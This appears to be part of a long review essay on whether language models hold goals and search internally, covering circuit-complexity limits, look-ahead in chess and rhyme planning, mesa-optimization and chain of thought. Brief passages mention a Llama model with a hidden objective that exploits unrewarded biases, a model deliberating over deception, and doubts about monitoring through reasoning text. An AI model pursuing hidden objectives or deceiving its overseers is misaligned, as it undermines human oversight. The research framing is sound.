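The philosophical question is whether "goal" is the right word for any of this. Goldstein and Levinstein consider interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs and desires if they best explain its behaviour, whatever its internal workings. On this view, whether a language model has goals depends on whether its outputs are stable enough for goals to be the best explanation. They call instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. A small change in the wording of a question can produce very different behaviour, which is hard to reconcile with a model that keeps finding new means to the same end.

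A model whose outputs vary between conversations could still have lasting goals in two ways. Each conversation might create a separate agent, with its goal held in the context. An agent started to play chess would aim to win, and that goal would have nothing to do with the poem the same model wrote yesterday. To test this, one should check whether the agent keeps to its goal within a conversation. Alternatively, the weights might hold one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and the outputs might vary because the model doesn't always say what it believes. Testing for this kind of goal requires many unrelated conversations.

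The chess policy does well on the first test, except that it plays indecisively in won positions. The Llama model with the hidden objective does fairly well on the second, since it exploited biases that nobody had rewarded it for exploiting. But its weak response to newly revealed preferences counts against a unified goal.

Goldstein and Levinstein also point out that current agents start every session with no memory of earlier ones, and so never build up lasting beliefs. This is a weaker objection to lasting goals, because the Llama model also started every conversation without memory and still had its objective each time.

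They have other doubts about agents. Users supply an agent's goals. Training, instructions and requests also all influence its behaviour without a clear order of priority, so it may have a patchwork of tendencies rather than a coherent set of desires. They leave the question open and propose having language models play strategic games under many different prompts to measure whether their plans stay coherent.

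## What a fixed number of layers can and cannot compute

Even if a goal can last without stored memory, pursuing it may take planning, and a forward pass has few steps in which to plan. Gemma 3-4B sends every token through the same 34 layers, whether the question is easy or hard. The fixed depth limits how long a chain of reasoning the network can complete before it produces a token, but it doesn't prevent the network from searching, because a search can examine many options at once.

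### Serial depth

A forward pass can be drawn as a grid, with the words of the context from left to right and the layers from bottom to top. The vector at each point depends only on vectors one layer down, at the same word or to its left. Information therefore moves up one layer at a time, but it can move any distance to the right with each step. Every path from an input word to the output crosses at most 34 layers, however long the context is, because a longer context adds columns to the grid but no rows. A result computed in layer 30 at "cat" can't pass directly to layer 5 at "sat". It can affect lower layers only through the next sampled word.

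Layers are a crude unit, because attention involves more steps than a simple multiplication. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, instead count elementary operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The serial depth is the length of the longest chain in which each operation needs the result of the one before. For Gemma 3-4B with a context of T tokens, they calculate that it is at most

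6036 + 10 · log₂ T

The logarithm comes from attention, which has to add up T numbers. A network can add eight numbers in three rounds, by adding four pairs at once, then two pairs of sums, then the last pair. Doubling the list adds one round. At the model's maximum of 131,072 tokens, the bound is 6,206 steps, and doubling the context would add only ten steps. The total computation can grow with the square of the context length, as *A First-Principles Theory of Slow Thinking and Active Perception* (2026) points out, but the extra operations run in parallel.

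### The class TC⁰

Computer scientists study such limits with circuits, which are networks of simple gates. A circuit's depth is the longest path from an input to the output. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed depth, however long the input is, and a number of gates that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. These circuits use AND, OR, NOT and majority gates; a majority gate outputs 1 if most of its inputs are 1. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) explains that a majority gate lets a circuit count within a single layer.

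Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰, provided that the numbers inside it have at most about log n bits when the input has n tokens. Their proof replaces the transformer with gates, one layer at a time. A number with c · log₂ n bits has only n^c possible values, so a circuit of depth three can look up any function of it in a table. Attention also has to add numbers from the whole context, and gates that count can do this approximately in some fixed depth s. Each transformer layer becomes 9 + 2s layers of gates, so a transformer with d layers becomes a circuit of depth

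3 + (9 + 2s) · d

which doesn't depend on n.

Horn-clause satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a set of facts and if-then rules is consistent, probably lies outside TC⁰. The obvious method is to apply every rule whose conditions hold, add the conclusions to the facts and repeat. Each conclusion may trigger another rule, so the chain can be as long as the list of rules. The problem is as hard as any in P, the class of problems a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. If TC⁰ contained it, TC⁰ would contain all of P. The limit on transformers therefore depends on the conjecture that TC⁰ and P are different, which theorists widely believe but nobody has proved. Merrill and Sabharwal also list a standard form of AI planning among the problems that such transformers can't solve.

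Their theorem covers exact solutions for inputs that grow without limit. They say that it doesn't rule out a practical transformer solving hard problems on short inputs, and that feeding a model's output back into it falls outside their setup.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, later calculated how large a graph a fixed number of layers can handle when the task is to decide whether a route leads from one point to another. Under standard conjectures, no fixed number of layers is enough for graphs of every size. But 32 layers are enough for 128 points and 80 layers for 2.1 billion, so every two extra layers double the number of points. These figures show only that suitable weights exist, and training might not find them.

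### The argument that a forward pass can't search

To find a plan, a system has to try an option, judge where it leads and try another, and harder problems take more rounds. That seems to require a loop, which a forward pass lacks because each layer runs once. On this argument, a forward pass can't search, and anything in it that looks like planning is a shortcut learned in training. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) states the main premise, that a fixed budget of steps "cannot support search" because the computation has to grow with the difficulty of the input.

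The researcher Beren Millidge draws a distinction that makes the conclusion more precise. In *Deconfusing direct vs amortised optimization*, Millidge calls a method direct if it works out the best answer afresh for each new problem. Given a problem x, it looks for the answer a with the lowest loss:

a* = argmin over a of loss(a, x)

A chess engine does this when it builds a tree of possible moves from the current position. Amortized optimization does most of the work beforehand. Training takes many problems with known solutions and adjusts the weights φ of a function f until its outputs are close to those solutions:

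φ* = argmin over φ of the average error between f(x; φ) and the solution to x

A new problem then requires only one run of the function. For example, Ruoss and colleagues trained a chess network on estimates that Stockfish had already produced by searching.

Millidge expects direct and amortized optimizers to carry different risks. With enough computing time, a direct optimizer can behave in ways it never has before, while an amortized one can go beyond its training data only as far as its learned function generalizes. Next-token training is amortized optimization, but it might still produce a direct optimizer inside the network, called a mesa-optimizer. Millidge thinks a powerful mesa-optimizer would be "quite challenging" to implement because a forward pass has a fixed length and no recurrence or branching.

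Millidge holds this view tentatively and thinks larger networks or new designs could change it. Language models were already known to learn to solve regression problems from examples in their context, possibly by running something like gradient descent internally, which is one reason to doubt the view. A commenter objected that nobody knows what architecture a direct optimizer needs, and wouldn't rule out that a feed-forward network could be one.

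Even if the argument worked, it would rule out only search inside the network. Ruoss and colleagues' chess program steers its games towards a win whether or not its network searches.

### A search without a loop

Small searches don't need a loop. Suppose a player wants to look five turns ahead in a game with three possible moves per turn. The player makes the first, third and fifth moves, and the opponent makes the others. There are 3⁵ = 243 end positions. An ordinary program would score them one after another and then make 121 choices among three values to work back to the best first move.

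A wide network can do the same search in parallel, with a separate block of units to work out and score the end position of each of the 243 sequences of moves. The player makes the last move, so the network puts the scores into 81 groups of three and keeps the highest in each. The opponent makes the move before that, so the network groups the 81 scores in threes and keeps the lowest in each, which leaves 27. It keeps the highest again to get 9 and the lowest to get 3, and the highest of those three gives the first move. After the scoring, choosing the move takes five stages.

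Neural networks can easily make these comparisons. Many contain units that output x when x is positive and zero otherwise, and one such unit is enough to find the larger of two numbers:

max(a, b) = b + max(0, a − b)

A network can find the largest of three values by making two comparisons, one after the other. This network meets the definition of internal search, although no part of it runs twice.

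Looking further ahead soon takes too many units. Twenty turns would need only twenty stages of combining, but there would be about 3.5 billion end positions to score. A chess engine keeps its tree manageable by using early results to decide which branches to skip, so some steps have to wait for others. A network could reduce the width it needs by considering only the moves that look promising. Millidge notes that AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, similarly combines search with learned estimates. A network with fixed depth and width can therefore still search, but only up to a limited size.

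Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, prove a related result for finding a route through a graph. If the network has worked out which points lie within four links of each point, it can combine those lists to find everything within eight. Each further layer doubles the distance, much as the shuffle models of Li and colleagues combined ever larger groups of shuffles. A transformer with k layers, where k is at least three, can therefore look ahead

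1 + 2^(k−3)

links before choosing its next step. That is 3 links with four layers and 129 with ten.

This look-ahead identifies what the network can reach but doesn't rank the destinations, so it is only part of a search for the best outcome. The network also outputs each point it visits, and the formula covers only the computation between one output step and the next. Ma and Sojoudi prove that training on carefully chosen examples can produce a simpler, two-layer version of the search, but they don't prove this for the deeper look-ahead. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which leading models were almost perfect on small graphs, while transformers had more trouble learning the task as the graphs grew. Experiments on the internals of trained language models are needed to tell whether they contain searches of this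 kind.

### What training would put in the available space

porby's remark that language models have little space between input and output is about what training is likely to produce, not about what could fit. The *FAQ* argues that training will probably trim anything irrelevant to prediction, because the network could use the same space for something that improves its predictions.

For contrast, porby imagines a predictor that contains an entire simulated world. The context arrives as a scroll of runes. A hero spends several years on a quest to interpret it, then sends back a scroll of 50,257 runes, which serves as the prediction. Such a world has room for inhabitants with all sorts of goals, and one of them might guess the nature of their reality. porby worries about excessive internal space "allocated in the wrong way", such as to simulating sentient beings. The *FAQ* also warns that some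 kinds of training that could count as predictive leave far more freedom than the usual training of autoregressive transformers.

This is a good reason to doubt that a network would devote much space to a search that doesn't help it predict. But some searches do help, such as looking ahead to predict the next move in the record of a game between strong players. porby agrees that strong predictors almost certainly run optimization processes internally, but distinguishes using these for prediction from pursuing a goal in the outside world. If that is right, the training, rather than the number of layers, keeps the search tied to prediction.

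A transformer might also spread a search across the context, with the computation at each word exploring a different branch. porby argues that training discourages this. The network can learn to prepare for later words, but at an early word it doesn't have access to the words that follow. Computation that is useful for many possible continuations will therefore help more often than computation on one specific branch, which is wasted if the text goes another way. porby concludes that training blocks many forms of this search.

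As porby acknowledges, the argument is weaker when the continuation is easy to foresee, because then the network can specialize. It is also weaker for words that come after a question, since the computation at each word can use the whole question. It doesn't apply to the search through 243 end positions, which could run entirely at the last word.

### Long deliberation within one output

Fixed depth does rule out some kinds of thinking. If a plan takes 10,000 elementary steps, each depending on the one before, and no shortcut exists, Gemma 3-4B can't compute it in one forward pass, because the longest chain of dependent steps in a pass is at most 6,206. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore expect that a network of limited depth can't easily do much planning within a single pass.

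It is often hard to know whether a shortcut exists. Models learned to track shuffled objects in a few rounds, even though the task seems to require following the shuffles in order. *A First-Principles Theory of Slow Thinking and Active Perception* describes it as plausible that long chains of functions, each applied to the result of the last, generally need a depth that grows with the length of the chain, but this is an open conjecture.

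Some evidence suggests that the limit matters in practice. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A model with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6% of the problems when it wrote out intermediate steps, but only 5.2% when trained to answer without them.

A larger model doesn't necessarily have more depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also automatically calculated a bound of 4,096 steps for a 91-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. The bound for the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 was 11,268 steps.

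This matters for safety because a fixed number of layers limits how much step-by-step reasoning a model can do before it produces its next token. A model that had to check thousands of contingencies one after another before deciding whether to deceive someone couldn't finish in one pass. But it could write down intermediate results and continue from them in later passes.

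## Search and planning found inside trained networks

Researchers examining the internals of trained networks have found good evidence of look-ahead within a single forward pass in a chess network, and more limited evidence of it in language models.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a tree search with a neural network. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters that reads a position and gives a probability for each legal move. It processes the board's 64 squares the way a language model processes tokens, except that each square can take in information from all the others. Using one forward pass per move, it is rated above 2600 on Lichess.

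Training adjusted the new network to match the results of tree searches by an earlier version of the engine. It is therefore a predictor, but like Ruoss and colleagues' chess network, it predicts the output of a program that searches for wins.

Jenner and colleagues wanted positions that were hard to solve by rules of thumb. From 900,000 Lichess puzzles with a single winning line, they kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker version didn't. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. Giving up the knight makes sense only because of the rook move. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should affect whether it moves the knight.

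They tested this with activation patching, the method of copying activations between runs that Li and colleagues used on their shuffle models. They made a small change to each position, such as removing a piece, so that the network preferred a different move. They then reran the original position, but took the activations for one square in one layer from the changed position. In layer 10, doing this to the square of the player's follow-up move (h4 in the example) reduced the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the first move's square and the square they had changed, had an average effect of 0.55.

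One attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the follow-up square to the first move's square. When Jenner and colleagues set that single attention share to zero, out of about 1.5 million in the network, the log odds fell by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Other heads attend between squares that are a knight, bishop or rook move apart. Blocking information from the follow-up square in the heads for the relevant piece lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the longer puzzles, which suggests that the network uses these heads to compute what the piece would do there. A probe identified the follow-up square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a network with random weights.

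These results show look-ahead along one line of play. Internal search would also require the network to compare different lines, which Jenner and colleagues didn't test. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found some evidence that it does. Cruz used 609 puzzles with two good lines, where the network gave each first move a probability of about one half. Patching the follow-up square of one line often made the network more likely to choose the other, as one would expect if the probability of a first move depended on how promising the rest of its line was. Cruz also found traces of moves as far ahead as the seventh, counting both players' moves, but the probe was much less accurate at that distance. A search through a few such lines could fit into 15 layers if it examined them in parallel, like the search through 243 end positions. However,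 Cruz says that the results can't definitively separate true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

Even when the look-ahead works, it doesn't always decide the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move Leela's network would choose if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 difficult puzzles in which the network had the right move at an intermediate layer and then dropped it. Jenner and colleagues' tests gave similar though somewhat weaker results on these puzzles, so the look-ahead was still running. But 87.3% of the puzzles involved a sacrifice, and the late layers increasingly favoured safe moves. When Sandmann and colleagues altered the activations so that the network put less weight on the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

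The training objective did not require this caution. Sandmann and colleagues ran the engine's training search on the same positions, and 93.1% of its visits went to the right move, so a network that matched the search would have solved them. The positions probably never came up in training, and the network seems to have applied a preference for safety that usually works.

The Leela studies are mainly evidence about internal search. They don't test persistence, since each position is a separate call. They also show that finding look-ahead doesn't establish how well a system steers, because this network reaches checkmate less reliably than its look-ahead alone would suggest.

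### Planning a rhyme

Leela predicts the output of a search, so it isn't surprising that looking ahead helps. Most text doesn't come from a search, but people sometimes write with a later word in mind. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, writes a rhyming couplet. Given a first line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

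To trace the computation, Lindsey and colleagues trained a substitute for part of the network, with 30 million features, many of which respond to a recognizable concept. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active. The "rabbit" features also helped produce the word "like" earlier in the line than the rhyme. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features in the original model, it wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. In 25 other poems, they activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and 70% of the new lines ended in the chosen word.

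The planned-word features were active only at the line break, and changing them at other positions had no effect. The model must therefore use attention to retrieve the plan from the line break when it produces later words.

This is one model that Anthropic had tuned as an assistant, so its training went beyond prediction. Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word features in only about half the poems they investigated. Either their method missed these features in the other poems or the model doesn't always plan.

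Later studies have been stricter about what counts as planning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, point out that if a model always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe can probably predict its later numbers, although the task requires no planning. They require that an internal representation of a later word cause the model to write both that word (forward planning) and words that lead up to it (backward planning). *Where's the Plan?* (2026) similarly distinguishes places in the network where a probe can find the rhyme from places where swapping in another rhyme changes what the model writes.

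Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". A model should predict "an" here only if it also predicts that "accountant" will follow. Only the largest model reliably predicted "an" when it was correct, and the two smallest always predicted "a". In the largest model, features for "accountant" were active before the article. Suppressing such features made "an" less likely. Where a model had wrongly ranked "a" above "an", amplifying them made "an" more likely.

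Couplets gave a weaker result. The larger models usually began the second line with little sign of a plan, and near its end they used the first line to get the sound they had to match. Hanna and Ameisen could change that sound by altering features at the end of the first line, and the larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words before the rhyme didn't lead up to it any better than the words of the original line did, so the models were planning forward but hardly backward. In a small minority of couplets, a feature for a specific word such as "night" became active a little early in the 14-billion-parameter model, which may have helped it set up a short phrase like "in the night".

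Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They changed the activations of a single token near the end of the first line, using the average difference between lines with one rhyme and lines with another. This changed both the rhyme and the words before it. One Gemma model had ended its line with "where true joy will sing" but wrote "bathed in a golden light" after the change. To look for backward planning, they took second lines that the models had written normally, removed the first line and the last word, and asked the model to fill in the missing word. All the models chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance.

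The two studies disagree partly because they test the line differently. Doing better than chance is fairly easy, since a line about hunger that follows one about a carrot might suggest "rabbit" even if no plan had shaped it. Hanna and Ameisen used a harder test, comparing a line written for a new rhyme with the original line. Nearly all of Maar and colleagues' models came in a base version as well as a tuned one, so their results are also evidence about models trained only to predict.

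Rhyme planning shows some outcome-steering and some persistence. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the planned word "rabbit", the model still rhymed with a different word, and the plan influenced words throughout the line. But the outcome is a property of the text, and the plan lasts only until the line ends. The researchers found two candidate words active at the same time but didn't show that the model scores them against each other.

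### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) describes two ways a network trained to predict the next word could prepare for later ones. In pre-caching, the network computes something at one position because it will help with later predictions, even if it doesn't help with the next word. In the breadcrumbs explanation, the network computes only what helps with the next word, and this turns out to be useful later too. The "accountant" feature could be a breadcrumb, because the model uses it immediately to choose between "a" and "an". The "rabbit" feature looks more like pre-caching, because at the line break it is little help in predicting the next word, "His".

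Ordinary training allows pre-caching because of how it assigns credit for errors. Imagine that each position i has its own copy of the weights, θᵢ, and let ℓⱼ be the loss on the prediction made at position j. The computation at position i affects the prediction there and, through attention, every later one. The gradient that adjusts θᵢ is therefore

∂ℓᵢ/∂θᵢ + the sum over all j > i of ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ

The first term favours computations that help predict the next word, and the others favour those that help predict later words. In a real network all positions share the same weights, so training adds up these gradients across positions. A commenter corrected habryka on this point. But the later words come from the training text, so the extra terms reward preparation for whatever comes next and never reward an output for its effects.

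Wu and colleagues measured how much these extra terms matter by training models without them, which they call myopic training. They first designed a task in which pre-caching is valuable. A two-layer transformer reads a list of random numbers. It usually has to report the current number, but with probability p it has to report the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers x. Computing each sine when its number arrives is much easier than computing ten at once. With p at 1%, the network has about a 90% chance of never needing a given sine. Ordinary training still taught it to compute the sines in advance, and its loss was 0.096. The myopic model's loss was 1.10, not much better than the 1.26 from always answering zero.

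On ordinary English text, a model with GPT-2's design (124 million parameters) had a slightly higher loss after myopic training (3.40) than after normal training (3.28). The loss was 5.33 when Wu and colleagues cut off all information from earlier positions, so about 94% of the benefit of context remained without pre-caching. The gap between normal and myopic training grew with size in a series of models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, so the GPT-2 result may not hold for much larger models.

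*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) supports the breadcrumbs hypothesis with a test on the language model Gemma 2. Linear maps trained to predict words up to five tokens ahead from the model's activations relied less on features that had developed through pre-caching than on features that directly helped predict the next word. This is good evidence about why nearby words are predictable in general, but it doesn't rule out pre-caching in special cases such as rhymes. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that the amount of look-ahead depends on the task. The computation before each output was informative mainly about the next few tokens in models trained on an artificial grammar, but about much later tokens in models trained to find longer paths through graphs.

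Backward planning can reduce the loss in the same way. A poet who wants to end a line with "rabbit" chooses earlier words that lead to it, so a model that guesses the rhyme can predict those words better. The plan the model represents may be its guess about the poet's plan.

### Path-star graphs

Training sometimes doesn't produce look-ahead even when look-ahead would reduce the loss. Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan showed this in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) with a simple path-finding task on a path-star graph, which has a central point with several separate paths leading out from it. The network reads the links in random order, along with the centre and the end point of one path, and has to write out that path from the centre. A person could solve this by starting at the end point and following the links back.

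Only the first step is hard. After that, each point has only one link leading onwards, so the network can look it up in the list. In training, it always reads the correct earlier steps, so it soon learns to look up the next link, which *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) calls a "flawed cheat". Once it does, the later steps leave no error that could teach it to look ahead. It has to learn the first step from the error on that one token, and *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) reports that it ends up choosing a path at random, which is right 20% of the time when there are five paths.

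*The Belief State Transformer* argues that the remaining task is at least as hard to learn as parity, which means deciding whether a string of digits contains an odd number of ones. A rule that ignores even one digit does no better than guessing, so training does not reward partial progress.

The networks fail even on new graphs of the same size and shape as those they trained on. Bachmann and Nagarajan tested two families of architecture to show that next-token training causes the problem, rather than one particular design. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) calls the failure surprising, because the end point alone identifies the right path.

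Arvid Frydenlund disputes what the failure shows in a paper for the 2025 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Frydenlund attributes it to excess supervision that teaches the shortcut, and shows that standard transformers can learn the task when trained differently. On that account, the failure on path-star graphs comes from one kind of training example, not from a general inability to plan.

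The loss favours finding the path. With five equally likely paths, guessing the first step gives a loss of ln 5, or about 1.61, on that token, while knowing it gives zero, so a perfectly trained predictor would solve the task. The result is therefore evidence that ordinary training can fail to produce internal search, but it doesn't prove that better training would fail too.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the same feature of training may weaken planning in ordinary text. If a model fails to predict "an" before "accountant", the training text supplies the "an" anyway. A model trained by reinforcement learning on its own outputs has to continue from its own mistakes, so this training may encourage planning more.

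### Gradient descent inside a forward pass

A transformer may also contain an optimization process that doesn't look ahead. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023), Johannes von Oswald and colleagues proposed that next-token training leads a transformer to run a learning algorithm on its context. They hypothesized that the network fits a small model to the tokens so far, improves it by gradient descent and uses it to predict the next token. They called this mesa-optimization, a term from Hubinger and colleagues.

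Suppose the context contains pairs of numbers, xᵢ and yᵢ, and the network has to predict the y that goes with a new x. The small model could be y = w · x, with w starting at zero. Its error on the context is

L(w) = ½ · the sum over i of (w · xᵢ − yᵢ)²

A single gradient step of size η changes w from zero to η times the sum of xᵢ · yᵢ. The prediction for the new x is then

η · the sum over i of yᵢ · (xᵢ · x)

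An attention layer can compute this sum directly if it leaves out the softmax. The new x is the query, each xᵢ is a key and each yᵢ is a value. If the pairs are (1, 2) and (2, 4) and η is 0.1, the first step gives w = 1. Two more steps, which further layers could carry out, give 1.5 and 1.75. For a new x of 3, the predictions after each step are 3, 4.5 and 5.25, approaching the correct answer of 6.

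*Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* proves that transformers with this simplified attention can minimise such errors, then examines what trained models do. Jenner and colleagues later cited the work as an interesting case of learned optimization. They noted that such research had used simple tasks and specially trained models, and called in-context learning algorithms "quite distinct from look-ahead".

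It is debatable whether this counts as internal search. A gradient step adjusts one value of w rather than generating several options and scoring them. The network can also make the prediction without ever computing L, so it is unclear in what sense it explicitly represents an objective, as Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires. If this does count as search, its objective is to fit the numbers already in the context. A network can fit them very well without any preference about what happens after it gives its prediction.

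### Telling a plan from a preference

Looking ahead and reducing an internal error can both serve accurate prediction. To show that a predictor wants some outcome, one would have to find outputs that depart from accurate prediction in ways that favour that outcome. For example, a language model that wanted rhymes would supply them even when continuing a poem by someone who plainly couldn't rhyme. A model without that preference would predict the bad rhyme, as it should predict a weak chess player's blunder.

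The couplet experiments can't separate these two models, because the prompts called for a rhyme and both models would have written one. Leela is similarly hard to test. Its network learned from a search for winning moves, so predicting the search and trying to win usually lead to the same move. In the puzzles that Sandmann and colleagues collected, the network chose a safe move, although predicting the search and trying to win would both have led to the sacrifice.

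## Chain of thought as a loop through text

A transformer can get around its fixed depth by writing a chain of thought, intermediate text that it reads back before it answers. The output of one pass becomes input to the next, which makes the network recurrent, and the amount of step-by-step computation grows with the length of the text.

### A long, narrow loop

Take a transformer with 80 layers. If somebody else wrote the 10,000 tokens in its context, information can pass through at most 80 layers before the next token comes out. If the model writes the 10,000 tokens itself, each pass ends with a token at the top of the network, and the sampling program feeds that token in at the bottom for the next pass. A partial result can therefore go through all 80 layers again for every token:

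80 layers × 10,000 tokens = 800,000 layer steps, one after another

Each turn of the loop carries very little information. With a vocabulary of 131,072 (2¹⁷) tokens, a token can carry at most 17 bits, so all 10,000 tokens hold at most about 21 kilobytes. A single vector in Gemma 3-4B has 2,560 numbers, which take up 40,960 bits at 16 bits each. Later passes can also read the vectors from earlier positions, but only the sampled token returns a result to the first layers, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues note.

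Seventeen bits are enough for many calculations. For example, a model can track five objects through a long series of shuffles by writing down their order after each one. There are only 120 possible orders, so each order takes less than 7 bits to record.

For the loop to work, the model has to choose the tokens itself. If a program inserts dots before the answer, the network can compute at more positions, but no result from the top layers returns to the bottom. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses this to explain an earlier experiment in which models that wrote only dots did no better than models that answered immediately.

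### How power grows with the number of steps

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, studied arithmetic expressions such as (2 + 3) × (4 − 1). They proved, under a standard conjecture, that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't give the value immediately for expressions of every length, unless its size grows faster than any fixed power of the length. But five layers of constant width are enough if the model may write a derivation that carries out one operation per line:

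(2 + 3) × (4 − 1) = 5 × (4 − 1) = 5 × 3 = 15

Each line needs only a shallow computation, and the next line starts from its result. The proof uses arithmetic modulo a prime number so that every number is a single token. When Feng and colleagues trained transformers on this and three other tasks, the models that answered directly mostly stayed below 60% accuracy, while those trained on written derivations learned to produce complete solutions.

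Li and colleagues proved a more general result by having a transformer simulate a circuit, with one token for each gate. At each step, attention retrieves the values of the gate's two inputs, a small network computes the gate's output, and the model writes it as a 0 or a 1. That value enters the next pass at the first layer, so its depth resets to zero. A transformer of fixed depth that writes T tokens can therefore compute anything that a circuit of T gates can, although the construction allows different weights for each input length.

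A very short chain helps much less. With only c · log₂ n binary tokens, there are n^c possible chains, so a shallow circuit can try them all in parallel and keep the one the model would have written.

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out which problems a transformer can solve with chains of different lengths, given an input of n tokens.

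| Tokens written before the answer | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most the problems a computer can solve with working memory proportional to log n |
| About n | Every problem that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve, such as tracking shuffles, and possibly more |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |

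The last row includes Horn-clause satisfiability, which a single pass probably can't solve. A model that can write intermediate steps may derive one conclusion, add it to the text, and then apply the next rule.

Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, showed that there is no length beyond which extra steps stop adding power. If r(n) is any reasonable chain length of at least n, then for every ε > 0

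CoT(r(n)) ⊊ CoT(r(n)^(1+ε))

where CoT(r(n)) is the class of problems that transformers can solve with about r(n) written steps. Going from n steps to n^1.01 steps already brings new problems within reach. Combining the earlier results directly would only have separated n steps from n⁹.

Some problems also need long chains. In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025), Amiri, Huang and colleagues proved minimum chain lengths for a simplified transformer in which each attention head reads a single position. According to the summary in *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026), the chain for multiplying two numbers or finding a median has to grow at least in proportion to the length of the input.

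Most of these theorems show that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them, and several assume an idealized form of attention. Merrill and Sabharwal add that running a large model for a polynomial number of passes would probably be impractical. But experiments also show that a chain helps. When Li and colleagues trained small transformers to track shuffles of five objects, the models without a chain mostly scored about 20%, the same as guessing. Giving them the intermediate orders as extra training targets, without letting them write the orders down, didn't solve the problem. Models that used a chain learned the task, so the benefit came from rereading the intermediate results and not just from the extra training targets.

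### A search carried out in text

Suppose the context contains some timetables and fares, along with a request for the cheapest way to reach the airport by 9:00. A model might write:

> The options are the bus, the train and a taxi. The bus arrives at 9:10, which is too late, so it is no longer an option. The train arrives at 8:35 and costs £12. The taxi arrives at 8:20 and costs £55. Both are in time, and the train is cheaper, so the answer is the train.

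The network compares 9:10 with 9:00 to write "too late", and later compares 12 with 55 to write "train" before "is cheaper". It doesn't need to consider the bus in the second comparison, because the text has already ruled it out. The system as a whole generates the options, scores them all and picks the winner, though no single pass has to do all of this.

One pass could probably handle three options. With thirty options and several connections, the same procedure would still work, but the text would be longer. If a tool result added to the text shows that the train isn't running, the model can also go back to the taxi, whose arrival time and price are still in the text. Its output then changes so that the traveller still arrives by nine, which is outcome-steering.

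Whether this counts as internal search depends on what one includes in the system. The network alone may contain no search, but the network, the sampling program and the text together meet Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer, with the objective written in plain English.

### Does the text only imitate reasoning?

One might reply that the model is only imitating what reasoning looks like. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object to calling intermediate tokens "reasoning traces" or "thinking traces" because the name suggests they resemble the steps a person would take. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) argues that such text seems to improve performance but needn't mean anything to the person reading it.

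This is a good reason for caution about using the text to monitor a model, but the text could still be part of the computation. Tokens could carry partial results from one pass to the next even if nobody could read them. And to imitate a calculation accurately, a model has to get its steps right. A model that continues "17 × 24 = 340 +" with "68" has produced the correct remaining product, even if we call the process imitation.

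A reasoning model's answers can depend on the text of its chain of thought. If they didn't, the imitation argument would succeed. *Ceiling of a Task* tested this dependence by letting four open reasoning models finish their chains, then replacing the chains with filler and forcing an immediate answer. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, fell by 52 to 60 percentage points. Qwen3-32B lost 82 points on the 2024 problems of AIME, a harder American competition. Shuffling the sentences of the chain changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, but shuffling the individual tokens lowered accuracy as much as erasing them.

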